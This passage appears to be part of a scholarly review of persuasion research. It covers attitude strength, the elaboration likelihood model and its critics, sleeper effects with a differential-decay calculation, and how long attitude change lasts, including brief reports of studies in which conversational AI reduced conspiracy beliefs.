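One-sided information helps because it keeps an attitude stable, as the stability path suggests. Someone who has heard only good things about a product will probably judge it the same way tomorrow, while someone who has also heard bad things may think of them when choosing. Many participants, however, acted before they had time to hear the other side. A commuter who has heard only praise for the buses will eventually experience their drawbacks, such as waiting in the rain.

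The last row contradicts earlier research, which found that attitudes based on direct experience guide behavior better. Much of the discrepancy comes from the study materials, because people who try out a puzzle usually find both good and bad in it, so direct experience tended to come with two-sided information. When Glasman and Albarracín controlled for such differences, direct experience was associated with a stronger link between attitudes and behavior, and comparisons within the same reports showed the same pattern.

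Accessibility and confidence also made little difference in comparisons between studies. The correlation was .55 in studies with less accessible attitudes and .59 in those with more accessible ones. For confidence, it was .52 and .59. Neither difference was significant, but both became significant when Glasman and Albarracín compared conditions within the same report. Comparing within reports is the fairer test for accessibility, because reaction times differ widely between studies for reasons unrelated to attitudes.

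The studies also cover a narrow range of situations. In 44 percent of the conditions, researchers measured behavior immediately after the attitude, and in the rest they waited from about 15 minutes to two weeks. Nearly all the participants were students in laboratories, and only one study took place in the field. Comprehensive exams were the topic in 46 percent of the conditions and puzzles in another 31 percent. We therefore know much more about how a new opinion of a puzzle predicts behavior in the next half hour than about how a campaign's effect on opinion influences behavior over the following year.

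### Which predictor matters most?

Conner and colleagues tested eight predictors on the same people. Starting in December 2020, they surveyed 477 British adults three times, a month apart, about six precautions against Covid-19, including face coverings and social distancing. In the first survey, participants reported their attitude toward each precaution and answered questions about the strength of that attitude. In the later two, they reported how far they had followed each precaution.

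To find out whether importance makes attitudes guide behavior, it is not enough to show that people who think masks important wear them more. The question is whether a more favorable attitude makes a larger difference when importance is high. The model for this is

log odds of full compliance = b₀ + b₁A + b₂I + b₃(A × I)

where A is the attitude and I is importance, each measured from its average. One extra point of attitude adds b₁ + b₃I to the log odds, so b₃ shows how much the effect of attitude grows with importance. Conner and colleagues estimated b₁ at 0.095 and b₃ at 0.127. For a person of average importance, one more point of attitude multiplies the odds of full compliance by 1.10. One point higher on importance the multiplier is 1.25, and one point lower it is 0.97, or practically no effect.

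Tested separately, six of the eight predictors affected how well attitudes predicted behavior. Attitudes predicted behavior better when people felt more certain, considered the precaution more important, felt better informed or saw it as a moral matter, and worse when they felt torn or their beliefs and feelings were inconsistent. How much thought people said they had given the matter made no significant difference, nor did whether their beliefs and feelings fell on opposite sides of neutral. When all eight predictors went into one model, only importance and inconsistency between beliefs and feelings still had an effect. When the model also controlled for how stable each attitude had been, only importance did. More stable attitudes also predicted behavior better, but stability explained little of the other predictors' effects. Importance must therefore strengthen the link between attitudes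 and behavior in some way besides keeping attitudes stable.

This result supports the role of importance, but I would not rely on it much. Participants rated how important wearing a face covering was, which is close to rating how good it is, and their answers correlated with the attitude itself at .78. Importance also predicted compliance far better than the attitude did, with each extra point more than doubling the odds. It may have remained a predictor partly because it was a second and better measure of the attitude. Participants also reported their own behavior, and the study left out accessibility because online reaction times are unreliable. Over two months, feeling torn also weakened the link between attitude and behavior, even with the other predictors and stability controlled.

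### Is the explanation circular?

If a strong attitude is defined as one that guides behavior, then using attitude strength to explain behavior is circular. For example, a psychologist might say that Maria rides the bus and Tom does not because her attitude is stronger, but under this definition "stronger" only means that her attitude guides her behavior more than his does.

Eaton and colleagues accept much of this. They call strength an "umbrella term" for several outcomes with different causes, rather than a single psychological property. Part of their evidence comes from attitudes toward capital punishment and abortion. Importance and knowledge were correlated closely enough that one common type of analysis grouped them. But a statistical model that combined them fit the answers badly, with error scores of 0.37 and 0.39, where 0.06 or less is acceptable. A model that separated them had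 scores of 0.03 and 0.06. A researcher who averages the predictors into one "strength score" may therefore hide differences such as the one between importance and certainty on election day.

Luttrell and Sawicki (2020), in *Attitude strength*, answer the worry about circularity by distinguishing predictors of strength from its defining features. "Maria rides because the buses matter to her" is not circular, because a researcher can ask her in advance how much they matter, and the prediction that she will ride can turn out wrong.

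The prediction that a more extreme attitude will be stronger sometimes fails. William McGuire found that people who agreed emphatically with truisms, such as that everyone should brush their teeth daily, were easily swayed by arguments against them because they had never had to defend their belief. Bechler and colleagues asked US voters to rate congressional candidates on a nine-point scale and later asked how they had voted. The chance of a vote rose steeply between 4 and 6, where dislike turns into liking, but changed little between 6 and 9, as liking became more extreme. These failures count against extremity as a predictor of strength, but they also show that the link between the two is a factual claim that can be tested.

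A better explanation would describe the structure of a strong attitude without referring to its effects. *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (2017) treats an attitude as a network of connected elements, such as beliefs and feelings about a candidate. If the connections are tight, the other elements help keep a belief from changing when an argument challenges it. In data on US presidential candidates, people who were more interested in politics had more tightly connected networks, and tighter networks went with more stable attitudes and a stronger link to behavior. These are correlations, but researchers can at least estimate connectivity without first observing behavior.

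The objection is still partly valid where stability is the explanation. Stability is half of the definition, and, as the calculation above shows, a more stable attitude can predict behavior better without influencing it more.

### Recent revisions

In *Attitude Strength* (2023), Petty and colleagues revise three older assumptions. One was that each predictor is either objective or a matter of self-perception. The review recommends measuring each predictor both ways, since how much Maria knows about buses is different from how well informed she feels, and both are useful. This may explain why thought made no difference in Conner and colleagues' study. They asked people how much they had thought about each precaution, whereas earlier researchers who found an effect had used more direct measures, such as having people list their thoughts.

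Some persuasion techniques may work better on strong attitudes, although researchers had assumed that practically all of them work better on weak ones. Tormala and Rucker describe a related case, in which people who supported recycling on moral grounds resisted practical arguments against it but were more open to moral arguments against it.

The third revision matters most for predicting behavior. Strong attitudes often guide behavior better than weak ones, but people whose certainty is threatened may act to prove or restore it, so a weak attitude can lead to more extreme behavior. If a colleague tells Tom that he doesn't really care about public transport, Tom might sign a petition, join a march and lecture his friends, but still drive to work. An observer who saw only the march would think his attitude was stronger than Maria's.

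## Do arguments change behavior more than cues do?

Maria and Tom may both rate the buses 6 out of 7, Maria because she has compared fares and timetables and Tom because a footballer he admires appears in the advertisements. Many psychologists would expect Maria's attitude to last longer than Tom's, resist criticism better and have more influence on whether she takes the bus. Experiments give some support to the first two expectations but very little to the third, because researchers who compared arguments with cues nearly always measured only attitudes or intentions. It is also unclear whether any advantage comes from the arguments themselves or just from the careful thinking.

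### The elaboration likelihood model

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) assumes that people want to hold correct attitudes but cannot examine every message. How much they elaborate on a message depends on their motivation and ability. People are more motivated when the topic affects them or when they enjoy thinking. They are more able when the message is clear, when they know something about the subject and when nothing distracts them. A commuter who wants to understand a leaflet but has a crying baby on her lap has the motivation but not the ability, and may rely on a cue instead.

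Elaboration ranges from no thought about the arguments to close scrutiny of every one, and the central and peripheral routes are the two ends of that range. The more people elaborate, the more arguments influence them relative to cues. The peripheral route can still take effort. Petty and Cacioppo compare it to a student who has not studied for a multiple-choice exam and reasons that "a" is seldom the right answer. He may think hard, but about exams in general rather than the question.

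Whether part of a message is an argument or a cue depends on the person. A hypothetical cigarette advertisement shows a couple riding through mountains, with a list of 20 reasons to buy the brand below. The scenery is an argument for a teenage smoker who wants to look tough, because it is a reason to choose the brand, but it is only a cue for an older nonsmoker, who just sees a pleasant picture.

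The same feature can also work in different ways at different levels of elaboration. Suppose a woman with glossy hair endorses a shampoo. Someone barely paying attention may like the shampoo because he likes her, which makes her a cue. Someone about to buy shampoo may treat her hair as evidence that the product works, which makes her hair an argument. If a reader is already thinking hard, liking her may bias how he interprets a vague claim about the ingredients. If he is unsure whether to read on, he may do so because of her, and so think more about the ad.

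Chaiken (1980) proposed a similar model in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*. Systematic processing resembles the central route. Heuristic processing means applying a simple rule learned from experience, such as "experts are usually right." In later versions of the model, people can use both at once, so a trusted speaker may add to the effect of the arguments or affect how people interpret them. Those versions also give more attention to motives other than accuracy, such as defending a view one already holds or pleasing an audience.

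### Razors and famous athletes

The best-known test of the elaboration likelihood model is an advertising experiment that Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann reported in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983). They gave 160 students a booklet of 12 advertisements, including one for an invented disposable razor called Edge. To vary involvement, they told half the students that they could choose a razor as a gift and that Edge would soon be on sale in their city. The others expected to choose a toothpaste and read that Edge was being tested only on the East Coast.

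Half of each group saw strong arguments, such as the claim that Edge gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. The rest saw weak ones, such as the claim that the razor "floats in water with a minimum of rust." The endorsers were either two sports stars or two ordinary people from Bakersfield, California. Students rated the razor from −4 to +4. The table shows how much each feature raised the average rating, calculated from the published group means.

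| Change in the advertisement | Low involvement | High involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Strong instead of weak arguments | +0.86 | +3.12 |
| Sports stars instead of ordinary people | +1.11 | −0.22 |

Involvement more than tripled the effect of good arguments and removed the effect of fame. But the experiment gives little direct evidence of the thinking that should explain this pattern. Students asked to list their thoughts about the advertisement listed about one each, and neither involvement nor the arguments changed that number. Petty and colleagues attribute this to the delay, since students listed their thoughts only after seeing all 12 advertisements.

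Students also said how likely they were to buy Edge. Strong arguments raised this intention, especially under high involvement, but famous endorsers did not, even where they had improved students' attitudes toward the razor. Attitudes correlated with intentions at .59 under high involvement and .36 under low involvement, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This fits the idea that the central route produces attitudes people act on. But the experiment ended with the questionnaire, so it did not measure behavior. The researchers could have done so by letting the students take home a razor and recording which brand they chose.

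### An opinion ten days later

Chaiken tested whether such attitudes last. Students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview in which an administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours or that the university should change to a trimester system. He gave either six arguments or two. Earlier in the interview, he had either praised undergraduates or called them immature. Some students expected to discuss his topic at a later session, and the rest expected to discuss a different topic.

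Right after reading, the students who expected to discuss the topic responded to the number of arguments, and the others responded to how likable the speaker was. Chaiken predicted this pattern, but the evidence for it was weak. Tests of whether involvement changed the effect of the arguments, or of likability, gave *p* values of .24 and .25. If involvement made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large about a quarter of the time. A smaller second experiment found a significant interaction, but it combined the two variables, so the likable speaker always gave one argument and the unlikable speaker always gave five.

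About ten days after the first experiment, an interviewer called the students, supposedly for a campus survey, and asked for their opinions again. The averages below are changes in opinion, measured in points on a 15-point scale.

| Group | Right after reading | About ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to discuss this topic, likable speaker | 2.48 | 2.78 |
| Expected to discuss this topic, unlikable speaker | 1.88 | 1.54 |
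| Expected to discuss another topic, likable speaker | 2.59 | 1.65 |
| Expected to discuss another topic, unlikable speaker | 1.18 | 1.00 |

The only significant drop was in the third row, where a likable speaker had persuaded students with little reason to study the arguments. Chaiken attributes this to the other group having more thoughts of their own to support their new opinion. A simpler possibility is that the students in the first two rows had a reason to keep thinking about the topic during those ten days, because they still expected a discussion of it at the time of the telephone call.

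### From attitude to behavior

The last of Petty and Cacioppo's seven postulates is that attitude changes produced mostly by weighing arguments last longer, resist opposing messages better and predict behavior better than changes produced mostly by cues. They reason that a person who weighs arguments repeatedly draws on what she knows about the subject, which ties her beliefs together and makes the attitude easier to recall, and that knowing she has thought hard may make her more confident in it. The comparison is fair only if arguments and cues changed people's attitudes by the same amount. They acknowledge that a cue can also produce a lasting attitude if people encounter it often enough.

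Haugtvedt and Petty (1992) tested the first two parts. They compared people high and low in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. An advertisement for an answering machine persuaded both groups about equally, but two days later those who enjoy thinking had kept more of the change. In a second experiment, people read a message about the safety of a food additive and then an opposing one. The opposing message had less effect on those who enjoy thinking. The experiments are reasonable tests of persistence and resistance over short periods, but neither measured behavior.

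The evidence usually cited for the third part comes from *Central and Peripheral Routes to Persuasion* (Cacioppo, Petty and colleagues, 1986), a study of the 1984 US presidential election. Attitudes toward the candidates predicted voting intentions and reported votes better among people high in need for cognition, meaning people who enjoy thinking. These measures are closer to behavior than a rating of a razor, although they are still self-reports. But the study did not try to persuade anyone. People who enjoy thinking may also follow politics more closely, which could explain why their attitudes matched their votes better.

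Sivacek and Crano (1982) came closer still to observing behavior. They asked students in Michigan about a proposal to raise the drinking age to 21 and invited them to help telephone voters. Attitudes matched willingness to help more closely among students young enough to lose the right to drink. Agreeing to make calls is a commitment, though it is not the same as making them. However, the students differed in how much they had at stake, and their attitudes did not come from arguments or cues that the researchers supplied. A 19-year-old who wants to keep drinking has a good reason to act whether or not he has thought deeply about the proposal.

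The same ambiguity affects the pooled studies of newly formed attitudes. Glasman and Albarracín found that attitudes predicted behavior better when people had been motivated to think while forming them, but not when people had been free of distraction. If careful thought alone explained the stronger link, both should help, because careful thought requires ability as well as motivation. One explanation is that researchers often motivate people by making the topic matter to them, and it still matters when they later have to act. A student who expects to sit a new exam next year has a reason both to study the arguments about it and to sign a petition later. Distraction usually ends with the message. The mixed result therefore suggests that personal stakes, as well as thought, account for some of the stronger link.

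### A disputed replication

Before asking whether arguments change behavior, we should know how reliably thinking increases their effect on attitudes. In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris found that the quality of arguments mattered more to people high in need for cognition. In 2016, Many Labs 3, a project that repeated well-known studies at many universities, did not find this pattern. In a reply that year, Petty and Cacioppo argued that the project's version of the study had several possible faults.

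Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) then tested whether some of those faults mattered. The original pattern appeared with their revised procedure but not with the Many Labs 3 procedure, which suggested that the replication had failed because of its procedure. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, repeated that comparison at nine sites with 1,219 participants. They found the original pattern with the revised procedure, but it was much weaker. They could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the old one (*p* = .135).

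The effect was small by Cohen's standards, with an f² of 0.025 and a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.056. Luttrell, Petty and Xu's estimate lay outside that interval. Ebersole and colleagues still recommend the revised procedure, with large samples. An experiment needs a little over 300 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of this size. With 160 participants, as in the razor study, the chance is about 50 percent.

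The razor study varied involvement, which may have a larger effect than a personality trait, so we can't use the nine-site result to judge how well that study would replicate. The result does show that the effect this part of the model predicts is real but weak when researchers compare people who enjoy thinking with people who don't. Any resulting difference in behavior is likely to be even weaker.

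### What makes an argument strong?

Petty and Cacioppo choose their arguments by pretesting them on people who are told to think about the message. They call a message strong if these people have mostly favorable thoughts, and weak if their thoughts are mostly unfavorable. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that strong arguments therefore persuade people who think about them by definition, so finding that they do is not a discovery. If the strong arguments failed to persuade attentive readers, researchers would conclude that the materials were flawed, not the theory.

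This objection applies to only half of the prediction. A pretest shows that the strong arguments appeal to people who think about them, but it does not guarantee that the same arguments matter less to people with no reason to think about them. The razor study found that difference. O'Keefe's point about failed tests is harder to answer, because in disputes like the one over Many Labs 3, each side can find fault with the other's procedure.

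Researchers can also judge arguments without measuring whether they persuade people. For *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), two judges examined 18 arguments that Petty and Cacioppo had used in favor of a compulsory final exam. They asked standard critical questions about each argument, such as whether something else could explain the benefit it claimed. About 90 percent of the answers were favorable for the strong arguments and 71 percent for the weak ones. By this independent standard, the strong arguments had better reasoning and their promised benefits were more desirable.

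The next experiment, with 60 Dutch students, kept the benefits the same and varied only the reasoning. In one argument, grades had risen by 34 percent at a university with such an exam. The weak version added that this university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period, which could just as well explain the rise. Students were no more persuaded by the better reasoning, even when they expected the exam at their own university, and only 2 of the 302 thoughts they listed concerned the flaws. With 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on attitudes, but the small sample less easily explains why students so rarely mentioned the flaws.

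Areni and Lutz found that readers of Petty and Cacioppo's arguments noticed differences in how desirable the benefits were but not in how likely they were. People on the central route may therefore mainly consider whether they would like what the message promises. An attitude formed that way could still guide behavior, but it may not rest on sound reasoning.

### One route or two?

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue that there is only one kind of persuasion. In their view, cues and arguments are both evidence, and people use both by applying if-then rules. Two readers can reason this way from different beliefs and both conclude that freon should be banned. One thinks, "If a chemical destroys the ozone layer, it should be banned; freon does, so it should be banned." The other thinks, "If an expert says something, it's true; Dr. Smith is an expert and says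 freon should be banned, so it should be."

Kruglanski and Thompson then have to explain why involvement so often strengthens the effect of arguments and weakens that of cues. One of their main examples is *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), which varied argument strength and source expertise and found this pattern. They point out that the cue in that study was a short statement at the start, while the arguments were long and came later. They list 13 prominent studies from both research programs, and in all of them the cue seemed easier to process than the arguments and never came after them. Involved readers may have responded to the arguments simply because they were willing to read further.

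To test this, they presented the cue at length, in a one-page résumé of a man who supported compulsory final exams. Students read the résumé and then a letter with his arguments. He had worked either on university curricula, which made him an expert, or on physical education for schoolchildren, which did not. Among students who thought the exams might come to their own university, attitudes averaged 0.22 on a scale from −4 to +4 when he was an expert and −0.95 when he was not. His expertise made no significant difference among students who thought the exams would be introduced elsewhere. Involvement therefore strengthened the effect of a cue, which it usually weakens. In a second experiment, the expert's advantage disappeared when involved students had to remember a nine-digit number as they read, much as distraction had reduced the advantage of strong arguments in earlier research.

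Defenders of the two-route model can reply that this was the central route all along. Petty and colleagues had written in 1983 that information about a source can serve as an argument and that features of a message can serve as cues. In an earlier shampoo study, attractive endorsers had unexpectedly influenced involved students as much as uninvolved ones, probably because the endorsers' hair looked like evidence that the shampoo worked. On this reading, students who study a résumé to decide whether to trust its owner are weighing relevant information. The reply fits the model but makes it harder to test. If a cue that works on attentive people counts as an argument, researchers need a way to tell the two apart before they see the results.

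Madsen and Wong (2023), in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, tested another theory, a Bayesian model in which the source and the argument are both evidence. In this model, a person updates the probability of a claim according to how strong the argument is and how reliable its source is, however carefully she thinks about the message. They asked 260 people how likely a fictional shopper was to follow a man's advice. Better arguments and more reliable sources both raised the estimates, whether the shopper was knowledgeable and motivated or neither. However, the participants were guessing how someone else would react, so the study is better evidence of how people think persuasion works than of how they respond when they themselves are distracted or don't care.

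Kruglanski and Thompson's critique is most relevant to behavior where it addresses the evidence that the central route has lasting effects. In a 1985 study by Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker, students received either strong arguments about a proposal from a prestigious source or weak arguments from a less prestigious one. The difference in attitudes lasted 10 to 14 days, but only among students whom the proposal would affect. Those students may have remembered the arguments, or they may have thought carefully about the source. Similarly, people who enjoy thinking may have studied the 1984 candidates' records and reputations as closely as their arguments. Careful thought about either arguments or cues could therefore have produced both results.

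An experiment could separate the effect of arguments or cues from the effect of length by giving people either arguments or information about the source, in long or short form, and recording what they do. The same design would suit a language model, since a long argument adds more text to its context than a short cue does. Kruglanski and Thompson varied the length of the source information in a third experiment, but their students, like those in the razor study, only filled in a questionnaire.

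## Does persuasion fade, last or grow?

Persuasion usually fades. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 datasets in which researchers measured opinions right after a message and again an average of 18 days later. Agreement with the message fell by 0.21 standard deviations when it came from a trusted source and by 0.11 when people learned nothing about the source. At the second measurement, both groups still agreed with the message more than people who had never seen it.

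But when the message came with a discounting cue, information that gives readers a reason to distrust it, agreement rose by 0.08. Suppose Maria reads a leaflet about how much commuters save by taking the bus, then dismisses it when she learns that the bus company wrote it. Two months later she may remember the savings without thinking of the company, and like the buses more than she did on the day she read the leaflet. Psychologists call such a delayed rise a sleeper effect. A researcher who asked Maria's opinion only on the first day would conclude that the leaflet had failed.

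### Which rises count?

A higher average at the second measurement can mean several things. The table gives invented averages, on a scale from 0 to 10, for people who read a leaflet from a source they distrust and for a control group that read nothing.

| Pattern | Readers, first day | Readers, six weeks later | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute sleeper effect | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0, then 5.0 |
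| Relative sleeper effect | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.0, then 5.0 |
| Rise shared with the control group | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.0, then 5.5 |
| Fading backlash | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0, then 5.0 |

The leaflet gains influence only in the first row. The second row counts as a sleeper effect only when compared with readers who trusted the source, whose average might fall from 7.0 to 6.0 in the same six weeks. The gap between the two groups shrinks, but neither group comes to like the buses more. In the third row, something else, perhaps a mild spring, has improved everyone's opinion. In the last row, the leaflet never persuaded anyone; it annoyed its readers, and the annoyance wore off.

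Kumkale and Albarracín could rule out a backlash because, from the start, people who received a discounting cue agreed with the message slightly more than the control groups did. But opinions in the control groups also rose by 0.08, so on average discounted messages did not gain influence, and the overall result is only a relative sleeper effect.

### From an army film to an editor's note

During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues measured US soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after some of them had seen an army propaganda film. The difference between those who had seen it and those who had not was larger after nine weeks. Among other explanations, the researchers suggested that people forget where they learned something sooner than they forget what they learned.

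Hovland and Weiss tested this in 1951 with messages on topics such as atomic submarines and the future of movie theaters, which they attributed to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trusted messages lost influence over time, while the distrusted ones held steady or gained a little. Kumkale and Albarracín calculated that the gains on the four topics ranged from 0.13 to 0.32, and any one of them could be due to chance. Most participants could still name the source, which counted against the forgetting hypothesis. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed dissociation, in which Maria still knows who wrote the leaflet but no longer thinks of the company when she thinks about fares.

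If dissociation explains the effect, reminding people of the source should undo it. Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953. Agreement with a distrusted speaker rose by 0.11 without a reminder and fell by 0.21 with one given just before the second measurement. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but neither was statistically significant.

Over the next two decades, researchers repeatedly found the relative effect but rarely the absolute one. Gillig and Greenwald ran seven tests with 656 people and found no absolute effect. Some reviewers recommended giving up on the idea.

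In 1978, Gruder and colleagues replied that most of these experiments had never given the effect a fair chance. They set four conditions:

1. The message must be persuasive when people see it without the cue.
2. The cue must cancel that persuasion completely.
3. People must come to separate the cue from the message.
4. They must do so while the message can still influence them.

Gruder and colleagues then had students read a long article against the four-day work week and underline its main arguments. An editor's note after the article said its conclusion was false. This produced an absolute sleeper effect, but a second message, about turning at red lights, did not.

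Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, tested which parts of this procedure mattered. In 16 computerized experiments, students read many short messages in one session and gave their opinions on each after a varying number of other screens. These experiments contained 26 tests of the sleeper effect. Five were significant, and in four of those the discounting cue came after the message. The average effect was tiny, at 0.065, when the cue came after the message, and slightly negative when the cue came before or with it.

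In their last experiment, Pratkanis and colleagues again had students read an article about the four-day week, then telephoned them six weeks later. Agreement with the article rose by 0.30 among students who had read the editor's note after it and fell by 0.08 among those who had read the note first. Only 8.4 percent of the students could recall what the note said.

### Why the cue has to come last

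Dissociation does not predict that order matters, because the link between a message and a cue could weaken whichever came first. Pratkanis and colleagues therefore proposed a third explanation, differential decay. They treat the message and the cue as two opposing communications, each with an effect that fades at its own rate. If both effects fade by a constant proportion each week, then

net effect after *t* weeks = M × 2^(−*t*/*m*) − C × 2^(−*t*/*c*)

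where M and C are the initial effects of the message and the cue, and *m* and *c* are their half-lives, the number of weeks each takes to lose half its strength. Suppose that a leaflet and the news of who wrote it each shift opinion by 10 points, in opposite directions, and that the half-lives are eight weeks for the leaflet and two for the news.

| Weeks | Effect of the leaflet | Effect of the cue | Net effect |
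|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10.0 | −10.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | +8.4 | −5.0 | +3.4 |
| 4 | +7.1 | −2.5 | +4.6 |
| 8 | +5.0 | −0.6 | +4.4 |
| 16 | +2.5 | 0.0 | +2.5 |

Opinion rises at first, even though both effects shrink throughout. It peaks in the sixth week and then declines, so a sleeper effect is temporary too. One of the computerized experiments also showed a rise followed by a fall, but within a single session.

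A cue that comes first undermines this in two ways. A reader who already distrusts the source can argue with every point as she reads, which makes M smaller, whereas a cue that comes last arrives after the arguments have influenced her. An early cue also makes her more likely to store the message and its source together in memory, so their effects no longer fade separately.

The message must also leave a lasting impression, and careful thought should help. Kumkale and Albarracín found that persuasion rose by 0.25 on average when the cue came last and readers had a good reason or opportunity to think about the message. This rise was significantly larger than the one in the control groups, which makes it an absolute sleeper effect. When the cue came first, persuasion practically didn't change, however much reason readers had to think.

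This evidence is narrower than it looks. Of the ten data sets in which the cue came last and the topic mattered to the readers, eight concern the four-day work week, and seven of those eight come from two closely matched experiments. When Pratkanis and colleagues used dozens of other topics, they found only a weak effect.

Kumkale and Albarracín also report that opinions rose most where the message had shown the least effect at first, as we would expect if a strong cue had initially suppressed the effect of a strong message. But the first measurement is used to calculate both the initial effect and the later rise. If chance makes that measurement too low, the initial effect looks small and the later rise looks large. They acknowledge that the pattern may be "a statistical necessity."

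The data on memory give somewhat better support. In the 11 data sets that included memory for the cue, the sleeper effect was larger where fewer people could recall or recognize it. This doesn't settle which explanation is right, because someone who can't recall the editor's note may have forgotten it entirely or may just need a prompt.

The same problem arises with warnings on false news stories. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* points out that a reader may see a story with a "disputed" tag and later receive it from a friend without one. Warnings in that study helped only briefly, so a test that ended with the first reading would have overstated their benefit.

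### When people remember the speaker instead

All three explanations assume that the source loses influence faster than the arguments do. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017), in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, saw no reason why this should always happen. For example, many Americans remember that Michael Dukakis was governor of Massachusetts, but few remember what he argued about prison reform.

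In one experiment, 215 students saw advertisements for an invented campus political party. Some saw strong proposals, such as more pay for students on work-study programs, from unimpressive candidates. Others saw weak proposals, such as cameras to show the length of the line at the registrar's office, from impressive candidates. In both cases the strengths and weaknesses canceled out, leaving the students neutral about voting for the party. The researchers then asked half the students detailed questions about the proposals and half about the candidates, and measured attitudes again 45 minutes later. The table shows the average change in attitude on a scale from −5 to +5.

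| What students saw | Questions about the proposals | Questions about the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Strong proposals, unimpressive candidates | +0.55 | −0.53 |
| Weak proposals, impressive candidates | −0.26 | +0.40 |

Attitudes moved toward whatever the students had been led to think about. The +0.40 shift is the new result, a sleeper effect for the source. It is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and the questions may have caused some of it, since they came after the first attitude measure. A smaller second experiment directed participants' focus while they read and found a similar effect.

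In the third experiment, students in Turkey read a professor's weak arguments for joining the European Union. A week later, support had risen by 0.44 among those who had rated the professor's expertise and trustworthiness, but by only 0.02 among those who had not. The students' initial attitudes were slightly more favorable than those of a control group, so it is unclear whether the weak arguments had limited persuasion at first. The result shows that persuasion can grow over a week, but it is a less certain case of a sleeper effect.

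None of these researchers measured behavior. The studies in Kumkale and Albarracín's review measured attitudes or beliefs, Pratkanis and colleagues asked for opinions, and Albarracín and colleagues asked students how they felt about voting for a made-up party. These experiments therefore don't show that a person who dismisses a message today will act on it next month.

### Changes that vanish within days

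A much larger study, *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai, Skinner and colleagues, 2016), found the opposite of a sleeper effect. It tested nine procedures that had earlier reduced bias on the Implicit Association Test, a timed pairing test of racial preferences. In one of the nine, a sham, the researchers told people how to fake a good score.

In the first experiment, 1,021 students took the test, either right after one of the procedures or, in the control group, without one. Most took it again about three days later. These are the four largest immediate effects, as differences from the control group in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean less bias.

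| Procedure | Right after | About three days later |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how to fake the test | 0.90 | −0.16 |
| Imagining a rescue by a Black man from a White attacker | 0.67 | −0.24 |
| Pressing a key when a Black face appeared with a good word | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Planning to think "good" on seeing a Black face | 0.43 | −0.04 |

None of the procedures significantly reduced bias at the second session. The first experiment was too small to rule out a modest lasting effect, so Lai and colleagues repeated it with 5,295 students at 17 universities, who returned after two days on average. In the combined data, all nine procedures reduced bias immediately, but none still did after the delay.

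Attitudes may have changed little in the first place, so this may not be very fast decay. The largest immediate effect in the first experiment came from people who had been told to cheat on the test. Those who imagined the rescue were also told to keep the story in mind during the test. An immediate score can therefore reflect a temporary way of taking the test. People's stated racial preferences did not change at either session.

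Lai and colleagues cite a count of 585 experiments on implicit associations, of which only 22 measured effects beyond a single session. Nine of the 22 found lasting change, seven did not, and six had mixed results.

### Changes that last for months

One conversation can have a much longer effect. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied door-to-door canvassers in South Florida who encouraged voters to take the perspective of transgender people. A conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice for at least three months. According to PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice study says*, 56 canvassers spoke with 501 voters, who were randomly divided into groups. The control group talked about recycling, so a friendly stranger's visit alone can't explain the difference.

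The result drew particular attention because in May 2015 *Science* had retracted an earlier canvassing study by LaCour and Green. LaCour said the original data had been destroyed.

Perspective-taking may not explain the lasting change. In the comparison from which Lai and colleagues took their nine procedures, exercises in taking a Black person's perspective tended not to work even immediately. The two studies also differ in nearly every other way. The voters talked with another person at their own front door, while the students mostly completed short tasks online. Broockman and Kalla relied on survey answers, which people can control more easily than their reaction times. We don't know which of these differences matters most, and neither study shows whether people later treated anyone differently.

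Conversations with a language model can also have lasting effects on people. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against their reasons in three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop was still there two months later.

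Political opinions seem to revert more than conspiracy beliefs do. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, contacted some of their British participants again a month after a conversation with a model and found that roughly two fifths of the original effect remained. One possible reason is that people often meet opposing views on taxes or immigration, while few hear a new defense of a particular conspiracy theory. This is a guess, because the studies also used different topics, prompts and participants. Both studies relied on what people said they believed.

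### When to measure

A single measure taken right after a persuasion attempt can therefore overstate or understate its later effect. It would have made the procedures in Lai and colleagues' study look effective and the article on the four-day week look ineffective.

The timing of measurement also affects what we conclude about behavior. Suppose the leaflet in the differential decay example increases bus trips during its second month entirely by making people like the buses. A researcher who measured attitudes only on the first day would find more bus trips but no change in attitude, and would wrongly conclude that the leaflet had worked in some other way. The opposite mistake is to measure an attitude at its peak and behavior after the attitude has faded. This may have happened with the toilet-training pamphlet that Festinger discussed, because much of its effect on opinion soon faded.

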